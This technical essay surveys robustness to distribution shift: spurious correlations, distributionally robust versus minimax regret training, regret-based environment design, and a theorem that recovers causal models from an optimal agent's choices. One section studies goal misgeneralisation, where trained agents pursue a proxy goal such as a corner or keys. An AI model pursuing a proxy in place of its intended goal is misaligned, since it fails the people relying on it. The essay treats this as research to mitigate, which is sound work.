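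In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found several cases in which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution did worse on shifted data. The usually suspected cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps in training but does not hold elsewhere. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass and camels on sand may label any animal on grass a cow.

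Wrong labels can reverse the relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on shifted data, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was spuriously correlated with the type of object shown. With correct labels, the two accuracies rose together. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and the models fitted these labels perfectly, accuracy on shifted data fell as accuracy on the training distribution rose. The relation remained positive, though weaker, for models that did not fit every noisy label.

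Their explanation is that a model memorises wrong labels by giving weight to features that are irrelevant to the task. Each weight may be tiny, but a shift can move many of these features at once. If a model gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 100 irrelevant features, moving each feature by one unit in the same direction changes the model's score by 1, enough to overturn any decision with a smaller margin. More data may not help, since in their simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it on shifted data.

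Accuracy on the training distribution can also correlate positively with accuracy on a shifted test set as a whole but negatively on a subset of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for examples on which models with higher training-distribution accuracy did worse. They used 1,800 models that classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, and tested them on images from a hospital system absent from the training data. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

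Three quarters of a test set can show the opposite of the overall trend. Suppose one model is better than another on the training distribution. On three quarters of the shifted images, it scores 68 per cent and the other scores 70. On the remaining quarter, it scores 80 per cent and the other scores 50. Its overall accuracy is then 71 per cent, compared with 65 for the other, even though it does worse on the larger group of images.

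Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models they had not used to find it, and randomly chosen subsets did not show the reversal. But they searched for unfavourable images, so their result does not indicate how often a real hospital would encounter such a mix. This matters less for a regret bound than for average performance, because the bound must hold in every domain of the family, however unlikely. The size of the problem also varies by dataset. In one made up of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a clear reversal appeared on at most 6 per cent of the test images.

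Many benchmarks may show accuracy on the line because they never test the relevant shifts. In the lamp example, copying would have zero regret on a benchmark without sensor tampering. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and conclude that most leading datasets probably do not meet them. They recommend building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

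Success under one shift does not guarantee success under another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on the SNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on seven other datasets for the same task. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model from each family on SNLI and four of the other datasets. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

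| Dataset | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

Both models do very well on the training dataset, but each does much worse than the other on at least one other dataset. OLMo2 scores 21.9 points higher than OPT on WNLI, and OPT scores 16.1 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail. These gaps are lower bounds on regret, so on a utility scale from 0 to 1, OPT cannot satisfy a regret bound below 0.219 over these datasets, and OLMo2 cannot satisfy one below 0.161. Boglioni and colleagues also looked for pairs of datasets on which performance consistently rises and falls together after controlling for accuracy on the training dataset. They found no consistent pattern, because a pair that correlated positively for one model could correlate negatively for another.

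## Regret compared with worst-case loss, and training methods that minimise the largest regret

Since low average loss on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret elsewhere, a developer who wants a regret bound has to train for something else. The most common alternative is to minimise the largest loss over the family, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). It chooses the predictor f that minimises

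max over P in Σ of R_P(f),

where R_P(f) is the expected loss of f under P, and Σ here stands for the set of distributions that the shifts produce. This is Wald's rule, with distributions in place of unknown states of the world. Savage's alternative is to minimise the largest regret,

max over P in Σ of [R_P(f) − R*_P],

where R*_P is the lowest expected loss that any available predictor achieves under P. If R*_P is the same in every domain, the two objectives choose the same predictor. If some domains are inherently harder to predict than others, the choices can be very different.

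### A noisy domain

Suppose we use a single number θ to estimate a quantity in two groups, and the loss is the squared error. The quantity has mean 0 and variance 1 in group A, and mean 1 and variance 4 in group B. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared distance from θ to the mean, so the expected loss is 1 + θ² in A and 4 + (1 − θ)² in B. The minimum expected loss is 1 in A and 4 in B. Subtracting these minimums gives a regret of θ² in A and (1 − θ)² in B.

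For every θ below 2, the loss is larger in B than in A. DRO therefore minimises the loss in B alone, which gives θ = 1 and a regret of 1 in A. Minimising the largest regret gives θ = 0.5, with a regret of 0.25 in each group. The table also includes ordinary training on a sample with 90 per cent of the data from A.

| Aim | θ | Loss in A | Loss in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
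| Lowest average loss | 0.1 | 1.01 | 4.81 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Lowest worst-case loss | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

DRO has a larger worst-case regret here than ordinary training does. It also ignores group A. If the mean of A were −0.5, DRO would still choose θ = 1, and the regret in A would be 2.25. A limit on worst-case loss implies only a weak limit on regret. Here, a loss of at most 4 everywhere guarantees only that the regret in A is at most 3.

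Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use an even simpler case to prove that DRO can fail in this way. In one domain the value is always 0.1, in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only available estimates of the mean are 0.3 and 0.6. DRO picks 0.6 because its largest loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But the largest regret of 0.6 is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for 0.3.

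Under squared error, regret also measures how close a predictor is to the truth. A predictor's expected loss is the noise in the outcome plus the squared distance between its prediction and the true average outcome for each input. The noise is the same for every predictor, so it cancels when we compute regret. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) show in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* that minimising the largest regret is therefore equivalent to minimising the largest squared distance from the truth, after subtracting the squared distance of the best available predictor for each domain. They argue that this is a more reasonable goal than low worst-case loss.

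### Minimax Regret Optimization

Agarwal and Zhang call the regret objective Minimax Regret Optimization (MRO) and study how to optimise it using only data from the training distribution. They describe each domain as a reweighting of that distribution, in which a function w gives every possible example z a weight w(z) and the weights average 1 over the training distribution. A weight of 3 means the example is three times as common in that domain as in training.

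The learner knows the list of weight functions but not which one will apply. By reweighting the same n training examples, it can estimate the loss of any predictor in any of the domains, and so find the lowest estimated loss in each. It then chooses the predictor f̂ whose largest estimated regret is smallest. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with high probability, f̂ satisfies the following for every w in the family at once:

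Regret_w(f̂) ≤ (the smallest worst-case regret of any available predictor) + an error of order B/√n,

where B is the largest weight. The error also grows with the complexity of the set of predictors and, slowly, with the number of domains.

The guarantee requires a loss between 0 and 1 that does not jump when the prediction changes slightly. It also requires a finite list of domains and weights no greater than B, so no domain may contain cases that never occur in training. For squared error and a convex set of predictors (one that contains every weighted average of its members), the error improves to order B/n. With B = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.001 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. DRO does not get this improvement for its own objective, because loss varies more from sample to sample than regret does.

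Even with unlimited data, the guarantee is no better than its first term. For example, the earlier agent predicts whether a lamp is on from a sensor reading that is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the family contains the training distribution and one in which the reading is flipped. The flipped domain is a reweighting with B = 9, since the reading and the lamp disagree nine times as often. An agent that cannot tell which domain it is in has a regret of at least 0.4 in one of them, so MRO cannot guarantee a regret below 0.4. Unlike a policy oracle, MRO has to use one predictor for the whole family, so it can achieve low regret everywhere only if one predictor suits every domain.

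### Algorithms for minimax excess risk

To compute f̂, Agarwal and Zhang set up a game between a learner and an opponent who sets the weight of each domain. All domains start with equal weight. In each round the learner fits the best predictor for the current weighted mixture, and the opponent then increases the weight of the domains where that predictor has high regret. Averaged over the rounds, the learner's predictors approach the smallest possible worst-case regret.

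In the example with two groups, if B has importance q and A has 1 − q, the best estimate is θ = q. At q = 0.5, the two regrets are equal, so the opponent leaves q unchanged. If the opponent responded to loss instead of regret, B's loss of 4.25 would exceed A's 1.25, and the opponent would keep raising q until θ reached 1.

The drawback is the cost. Each round requires fitting a model from scratch, and Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds, which for 10,000 examples means 100 million fits. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace these full fits with small updates based on individual samples. They use the term "excess risk" to avoid confusion with regret in online learning. Unlike Agarwal and Zhang, they assume that the learner can draw samples from every domain. Their basic method has three stages:

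1. Train a separate model for each domain to get close to the lowest possible loss there.
2. Estimate the loss of each of these models on fresh samples.
3. Train one shared model to minimise the largest difference between its loss and these estimates.

With m domains and T samples per domain at each stage, the worst-case excess risk is within order √((log m)/T) of the best possible. The number of samples required for a given accuracy is nearly the minimum for any method. Zhang and colleagues also give a version that interleaves the stages, so that developers can stop at any time and still have a usable model. Their proofs assume that the loss in each domain is convex in the model's parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks.

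Errors in the estimated minimum losses affect the final model. Suppose the separate model for group B is slightly too weak, so the learner estimates the minimum loss there as 4.1 instead of 4. The regret in B then looks 0.1 smaller than it is, the learner chooses θ = 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the true worst-case regret rises from 0.25 to 0.3025.

Hastings and colleagues avoid estimating the minimum losses by having an adversary look for a function of the inputs that predicts the model's errors. Pure noise can't be predicted from the inputs, so the method does not focus more on a domain merely because it is noisy. For neural networks, they simplify the procedure so that it needs less adversarial training. In their experiments, which included CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the simplified procedure performed comparably to MRO and took less computation.

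### Regret near the training distribution

Developers often have no list of domains and know only that the true distribution is probably close to the training distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) takes the family to be a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution reachable from the training distribution by moving probability a limited distance. Its example is a newsvendor who buys papers for 0.1 each, sells them for 2, and must order before knowing the demand. In the training distribution, demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

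| Aim | Papers ordered | Lowest expected profit in the ball | Largest regret in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average profit in training | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Highest worst-case profit (DRO) | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

An unsold newspaper costs 0.1 and a missed sale costs 1.9, so a large order makes sense when demand is uncertain. The regret-minimising order has a worst-case profit 1.02 lower than the DRO order's, but its largest regret is 5.72 lower.

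Fiechtner and Blanchet also find many problems in which ordinary training already minimises worst-case regret, or nearly does. If the loss is smooth and has a single best decision, then for a small ball, minimising worst-case regret barely changes that decision. For squared error, the decision does not change, however large the ball. The regret of an estimate is then its squared distance from the domain's mean, and the means in the ball extend equally far on both sides of the training mean. The example with groups A and B is different because its two domains do not surround the training distribution in this way. Where the regret-minimising decision does differ, it can be hard to find. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that for some piecewise linear losses, computing worst-case regret is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, although computing worst-case loss is tractable.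 They also provide an approximation that is easier to compute.

Researchers in control engineering often use a more demanding benchmark. Yan and Scherer (2025), in *Distributional Robustness in Output Feedback Regret-Optimal Control*, compare their controller with one that has access to all future disturbances in advance. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses a similar benchmark and notes that minimising regret can give more balanced performance than DRO, though possibly with a larger worst-case expected cost. But a benchmark with access to future values can bring back the problem with noise. In the example with two groups, it would have no loss because it would have access to every exact value, so regret would equal loss and the best choice would again be θ = 1. Regret removes the effect of noise in that example only because the benchmark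 is subject to the same noise as the agent.

### When worst-case loss is the better aim

DRO is the better choice when the harm depends on how bad the outcome is, regardless of how much of it was avoidable. An engineer who designs a sea wall has to limit flooding in the worst storm, even if no affordable wall would do much better. In the example with two groups, suppose any loss above 4.1 is unacceptable. The estimate θ = 0.5 has the lowest worst-case regret but exceeds this limit, while θ = 1 meets it. A developer can also minimise worst-case regret among the estimates that meet the limit, which gives θ ≈ 0.68.

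Minimising regret can also give a poor result when the benchmarks in different domains are hard to reconcile. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case with two domains and three predictors, which has the following losses if we set a small constant in their example to 0.01:

| Predictor | Loss in domain 1 | Loss in domain 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| f₂ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
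| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

MRO chooses f₂, whose loss is 0.01 lower than that of f₃ in domain 1 but 0.50 higher in domain 2. DRO chooses f₃, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Regret in domain 1 is measured against f₁, which is useless in domain 2. They suggest that this could happen in practice if the best predictor for each domain has a low loss because of overfitting.

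Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, object that minimising regret can offer less protection against the worst case than trusting the original prediction. This happens in the newsvendor example, where the regret-minimising order has the lowest worst-case profit of the three. In a revised version of their paper, Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the right response depends on the payoffs. When newspapers are expensive and profits are small, minimising regret can lead to a more cautious order.

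Kurtz and van Parys do not favour plain DRO either. Machine learning predictions are often accurate but rarely come with a useful error bound, so a family large enough to be safe may make the worst-case guarantee worthless. They propose controlling the difference between a decision's worst-case loss and the lowest worst-case loss any decision could achieve, for families of every size.

### Designing training environments by regret

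In reinforcement learning, the family is usually too large to list, so a method has to search it for domains where the agent has high regret. Researchers in this area call a domain a "level", as in a video game. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method in which a trained adversary builds the levels. In its main experiments, a level is a grid with a goal and obstacles, and the agent sees only its immediate surroundings.

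An adversary that minimised the agent's reward would build levels where the goal is walled off. This gives the worst possible outcome, but the agent can't learn anything from it. Such a level has zero regret, because no policy could do better. An adversary that maximises regret therefore has to build levels that are difficult but solvable.

Computing regret requires the reward of the best policy on each new level, which nobody knows. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main agent, the protagonist. Their method, PAIRED, repeats these steps:

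1. The adversary builds a level by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's highest reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the protagonist to lower this number, and the antagonist and the adversary to raise it.

If agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly, the antagonist scores highest on easy levels. The adversary therefore does best by building the easiest levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist cannot. These levels become harder as the protagonist improves.

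Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist. They also show when such a policy is sure to succeed. Suppose success always earns between 0.8 and 1, failure earns between 0 and 0.1, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret never exceeds 0.2, while failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least 0.7. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level.

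Nothing guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium, so the evidence that PAIRED works in practice comes from experiments. On two difficult human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 and 18 per cent of trials. Agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary succeeded in 10 and 0 per cent, and agents trained on random levels never succeeded. PAIRED agents still failed in most trials, which is far from a tight regret bound.

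### Levels where regret cannot fall

Regret can stay high on a level even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other, and the agent earns 1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess at random, which earns 0 on average. A policy suited to either maze earns 1 there, so the agent's regret is 1 in each. The earlier guessing agent had the same problem when it could not tell do(Y=0) from do(Y=1).

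The family can also include ordinary mazes, in which the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so an adversary that maximises regret keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes. An agent that guesses evenly in the T-shaped mazes has the smallest possible worst-case regret, even if it never solves an ordinary maze. A regret bound of 1 over this family therefore doesn't constrain the agent's behaviour in the ordinary mazes.

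Beukman and colleagues repair this by minimising regret in stages. They first find a policy with the smallest worst-case regret and note which levels the adversary uses. They then hold the policy's behaviour fixed in every situation that could arise in those levels, remove the levels, and repeat on the rest. They prove that this never raises the overall worst-case regret, and that at each stage the worst-case regret on the remaining levels falls or stays the same.

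One test of the ReMiDi training method used a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The agent can see the correct lever in some levels but not in others, and the stakes are ten times as high when it is hidden. A standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on the hidden levels and did no better than guessing even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi did as well as the standard method on the hidden levels and always chose correctly on the visible ones. In a simulated walking task, ReMiDi earned an average reward of 344, compared with 126 for the standard method.

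Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to cause the problem, which they note has not been a major one in many earlier benchmarks. Their method also requires checking whether a given sequence of observations and actions could have occurred in an earlier level, which may be impractical in complex environments.

### Minimax regret against goal misgeneralisation

An adversary that maximises regret should find the rare levels that expose an agent's wrong goal, like the CoinRun levels with a moved coin, and make them common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for agents with a true goal and a proxy goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese and reaching the corner where it usually lies. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than an amount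 C under the true goal.

Let a fraction α of training levels and a fraction β of deployment levels be distinguishing. The first theorem concerns training for average reward, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. If training stops within ε of the highest average reward, and α is no larger than ε, then a policy can meet this stopping condition yet pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment, with a regret above βC. For example, with α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy within 0.01 of optimal in training can have a regret above 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but whether training produces it depends on the learner's inductive biases.

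The second theorem concerns policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible. If the agent can see which level it is in, one policy can be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on each level and on average over any mixture of levels. In the example, its regret in deployment is at most 0.01. Conversely, any policy with regret of at most ε under every mixture has a worst-case regret within ε of the smallest possible.

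The proof is short because it already assumes a regret bound over all levels. The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything about the level. For example, adding Beukman and colleagues' T-shaped mazes to the family would raise the limit on regret in ordinary mazes from ε to 1 + ε, a limit that any agent would satisfy.

The harder question is whether training can find such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid environments:

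- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner during training and can be anywhere in the test.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish during training, and the two are apart in the test.
- In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time.

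The experiments compared training on random levels with two regret-based methods. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also randomly edits stored levels. Each regret-based method estimated the best possible reward on a level as either the highest reward the agent had ever earned there or the exact optimum computed by a separate algorithm.

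Agents trained on random levels pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 per cent of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly at 1 per cent. ACCEL with the exact optimum performed well in all three environments at every positive fraction tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

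The results were less reliable without the exact optimum. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels when it estimated the optimum from the highest reward the agent had earned. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated both the best possible reward and the regret on those levels. Regret-based methods also need a way to reach distinguishing levels. When training contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

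Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward function is correct on the distinguishing levels. A designer who has never thought about those levels may have specified the wrong reward for them, and a regret-maximising adversary would then train the agent on the levels where the reward is wrong.

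## How an optimal agent's choices reveal a causal model

Suppose training produces an agent with zero regret under every shift in the full family of mixed local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knows the agent's goal can work out the causal model of its environment from its choices alone. They look for thresholds where the better option changes, as it does in Manski's medical example when the probability of illness passes 0.25. In a similar example from Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. If an experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α and gradually raises α, an optimal agent switches treatments when their expected utilities are equal. The value of α at the switch gives information about how well the treatments work.

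### The theorem

Let G be the causal graph of the environment, P the joint distribution of its variables and U the utility function. As before, Σ is the full family of shifts, including masking, and π*_σ is an optimal policy under the shift σ. Theorem 1 of Richens and Everitt's paper states that, for almost all unmediated tasks with domain dependence,

{π*_σ : σ ∈ Σ} and U determine G and P over Anc(U),

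where Anc(U) is the set of ancestors of the utility. In other words, only one causal model of these variables is consistent with the agent's choices. The set includes variables that affect the utility only through the agent's decision, such as a symptom that a doctor observes. The theorem does not cover variables outside the set.

The converse is easier to prove. Anyone who has the causal model can calculate the expected utility of each decision under any shift and pick the best one. The model and the full set of optimal policies therefore contain the same information about the environment.

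People often cite the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, for the claim that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem proves only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function, possibly a trivial one, of the system's state.

### Finding the indifference points

In the guessing task, the agent earns 1 if it guesses the value of Y correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a questioner knows this but does not know any of the probabilities or whether X affects Y. The questioner can describe any shift to the agent and learn what it would guess.

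The questioner starts with do(X=0), and the agent names 0. This shows that Y is 0 at least half the time when someone fixes X at 0, but not how much more than half. To find out, the questioner needs a shift under which the other guess is better. One such shift is do(Y=1), as the utility function makes obvious. The questioner now describes a mixture that applies do(X=0) with probability q and do(Y=1) otherwise. If p is the unknown probability that Y is 0 under do(X=0), then in the mixture

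P(Y=0) = qp.

Naming 0 has an expected utility of qp and naming 1 has 1 − qp, so an optimal agent is indifferent between them at q = 0.5/p. As q rises from 0 to 1, the agent switches from naming 1 to naming 0 at this point. The questioner observes the switch at q = 5/7 and concludes that p = 0.5/q = 0.7.

An agent that acted as if p were 0.6 would switch at 5/6 instead. For every q between 5/7 and 5/6, it would name 1 when 0 was better, so it would not be optimal. An agent can have zero regret under every mixture only if it switches at exactly 5/7.

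Richens and Everitt's algorithm locates the switch by drawing q at random many times and counting how often the agent gives the guess that suits do(Y=1). That fraction approaches 5/7. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the switch would be faster, since ten questions would shrink it to less than a thousandth of its original width. Locating the switch is harder if the agent is imperfect and each question yields only one action sampled from its policy. Levine lists the number of questions needed in that case as an open problem.

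The same method works for other shifts:

| Shift | Agent's guess | Mixed with | Switch at q = | Result for the original shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X=0) | 0 | do(Y=1) | 5/7 | Y is 0 with probability 0.7 |
| do(X=1) | 1 | do(Y=0) | 5/9 | Y is 1 with probability 0.9 |
| No change | 1 | do(Y=0) | 5/6 | Y is 1 with probability 0.6 |

Y is 0 with probability 0.7 when X is fixed at 0, and with probability 0.1 when X is fixed at 1. The two domains differ only in the value of X, so X must cause Y.

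The answers would be different if Y caused X, even if the joint distribution of X and Y were the same. Y would then be 0 with probability 0.4 whichever value X was fixed at, so the agent would name 1 in both cases. If either shift were mixed with do(Y=0), the agent would switch its answer where the weight on the shift that fixes X is 5/6. We can therefore distinguish the two causal models from the agent's choices, though not from records of X and Y alone.

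The questioner still needs the probability that X is 0 in the original environment, which I will call r in the equation below, following the last row of the table. There Y is 0 with probability 0.4, so

0.7r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.4,

which gives r = 0.5. The questioner now has the complete causal model without having seen a single value of X or Y.

### From two variables to many

In a larger task, the questioner begins with any shift σ and notes the agent's decision, d₁. Domain dependence guarantees that d₁ is not the best decision in some state of the environment. The questioner can use the utility function to find such a state, and defines σ′ as a shift that fixes every variable at its value in that state. The mixture applies σ with probability q and σ′ otherwise.

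With more than two decisions, the best one may change several times as q rises. The expected utility of each decision is a straight line in q, apart from a scaling factor that is the same for all of them, so a decision that has stopped being best never becomes best again. The questioner looks for the point q* at which the agent gives up d₂, the best decision under σ′, for some other decision d₃. At that point

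q*Δ_σ + (1 − q*)Δ_σ′ = 0,

where Δ_σ is the expected utility of d₂ minus that of d₃ under σ, and Δ_σ′ is the same difference under σ′. Because σ′ fixes everything, Δ_σ′ follows directly from the utility function. This leaves one unknown:

Δ_σ = −Δ_σ′(1 − q*)/q*.

For do(X=0), d₂ is the decision to name 1, d₃ is the decision to name 0, and Δ_σ′ is 1. With q* = 5/7, Δ_σ is −0.4, which matches 0.3 − 0.7.

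To turn such differences into a causal model, the questioner starts with a variable V that directly affects the utility and chooses σ to fix every other variable. V then depends only on its direct causes, which are among the fixed variables. If V has two possible values, its distribution has one unknown probability, which Δ_σ determines.

If V has six possible values, there are five unknown probabilities and still only one equation. The questioner therefore adds a local intervention, a function that leaves one value of V alone and turns all the others into a single alternative, so that V again has two possible values. Repeating this for different values of V gives the whole distribution. The questioner then changes the fixed variables one at a time, and those that alter the distribution of V are its direct causes.

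The questioner next moves back to a direct cause of V, leaving V free to respond to it. Δ_σ is then a weighted average of differences that the questioner can calculate from what is already known about V, and only the weights are unknown. The calculation of r above is the simplest case. The questioner repeats this with the causes of that variable, then with their causes, until every ancestor of the utility has been covered.

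Some ancestors affect the utility only through what the agent sees. Suppose the guessing agent sees a sensor that gives an unreliable reading of Y, and the questioner wants to know the probability s that the sensor shows 0 when Y is 0. The questioner uses a mixture that applies do(Y=0) with probability q, leaving the sensor running, and otherwise fixes Y at 1 and the sensor at 0. The questioner then asks what the agent would guess after seeing a 0. A reading of 0 occurs together with Y=0 with probability qs, and with Y=1 with probability 1 − q. An optimal agent switches its guess when these probabilities are equal, so a switch at q = 4/7 gives s = (1 − q)/q = 0.75.

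The questioner masks all other inputs because they could indicate which part of the mixture had occurred. For example, if the agent could see X in the mixture of do(X=0) and do(Y=1), observing X=0 would be evidence that do(X=0) had occurred. The agent would then switch at q = 5/9 instead of 5/7, and the formula 0.5/q would wrongly give 0.9.

We can also use the finished model to find the best choice for goals the agent does not have. Suppose someone offers a prize for correctly saying whether X and Y are equal. According to the model, they are equal with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8, so the best answer is yes. Richens and Everitt conclude that knowing the optimal policies for one utility function under all these shifts is enough to find optimal policies for any other utility function of the same variables.

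### Beliefs and facts

Decision theorists have similarly used choices to infer what people believe about causes. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) considers a person who ranks possible interventions. Suppose a central banker cares about unemployment but is indifferent between two policies. One sets the interest rate at 3 per cent, and the other does the same and also somehow fixes unemployment at 5 per cent. This suggests that the banker expects the interest rate alone to bring unemployment to 5 per cent.

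Halpern and Piermont prove that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility in some causal model. They also establish when only one causal model fits. *Causality* (Schenone, 2018) gives axioms that hold exactly when a unique causal graph represents a person's preferences.

These results recover an agent's beliefs, which may be false. A person who wrongly thinks that X has no effect on Y can still have consistent preferences. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's choices are optimal in the real environment under every shift. This assumption is much more demanding than consistency, and it is why their questioner recovers the true causal model.

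### What each assumption does

The questioner has to know the utility function because the point at which the agent switches its choice depends on both probabilities and payoffs. If correctly naming 0 earned 2 instead of 1, the switch at q = 5/7 would imply that Y is 0 under do(X=0) with probability 7/15, or about 0.47, instead of 0.7. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a causal model and a goal.

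In this task, however, the questioner could discover the payoffs by mixing do(Y=0) and do(Y=1), since the probabilities are known in advance. The agent would switch to naming 0 when the probability of do(Y=0) reached 1/2 if the payoffs were equal, or 1/3 if a correct 0 earned twice as much as a correct 1. Halpern and Piermont likewise derive the utility function from preferences instead of assuming it. Assuming a known utility is therefore partly a convenience when the agent is optimal and the questioner can ask about every mixture.

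The questioner also has to know which variables make up the environment, including all common causes. Suppose a coin toss determines both X and Y, so that they always match, but the questioner's list omits the coin. Fixing either variable does not change the other, so the questioner would draw no arrow between them and conclude that they were independent, even though seeing X reveals Y exactly. If the list includes the coin, the method finds an arrow from the coin to X if X is an ancestor of the utility, and likewise for Y.

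The causal model that emerges depends on the choice of variables. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a companion to the LessWrong commentary on the proof, gives the example of questioning a person or a language model about health. Questions about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness would produce a different causal model from questions about dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy.

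The task must be unmediated so that the environment is the same whichever decision the agent makes. Suppose the agent's guess can influence Y. Under do(X=0), let Y be 0 with probability p₀ if the agent guesses 0 and p₁ if it guesses 1. In the mixture with do(Y=1), the agent switches when q(p₀ + p₁) = 1. A switch at q = 5/7 shows only that p₀ + p₁ = 1.4, so both could be 0.7, or they could be 0.9 and 0.5. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to mediated tasks with a different algorithm.

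The method needs domain dependence to find σ′. If one decision is best in every state of the environment, the agent never switches decisions, so there is no indifference point.

Finally, the theorem holds for "almost all" environments. Richens and Everitt treat the conditional probabilities and the utilities as parameters that can take any values between 0 and 1. In every exception, these parameters satisfy an exact polynomial equation. The solutions of such an equation have zero volume in the space of possible parameters, so parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of producing an exception.

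In their example of an exception, X affects only the variance of Y, whose mean is always 0, and the utility is D + Y. Changing X changes the variance of the utility but not its expected value, so the optimal policy reveals nothing about X. This example also lacks domain dependence, because the largest available D is best whatever Y is.

A cleaner exception adds a bonus to the guessing task. The agent receives an extra 0.5 whenever a third variable, Z, is 1, regardless of its guess. Z is a direct cause of the utility, and the task still has domain dependence, but no shift in Z changes the best guess, so the agent can be optimal without knowing anything about Z. Rewards that don't depend on the agent's choice are common in real life, so the exceptions may include many tasks of practical interest even though they form a set of zero volume. However, leaving Z out of the recovered model does little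 harm to the agent's decisions, since Z is irrelevant to them.

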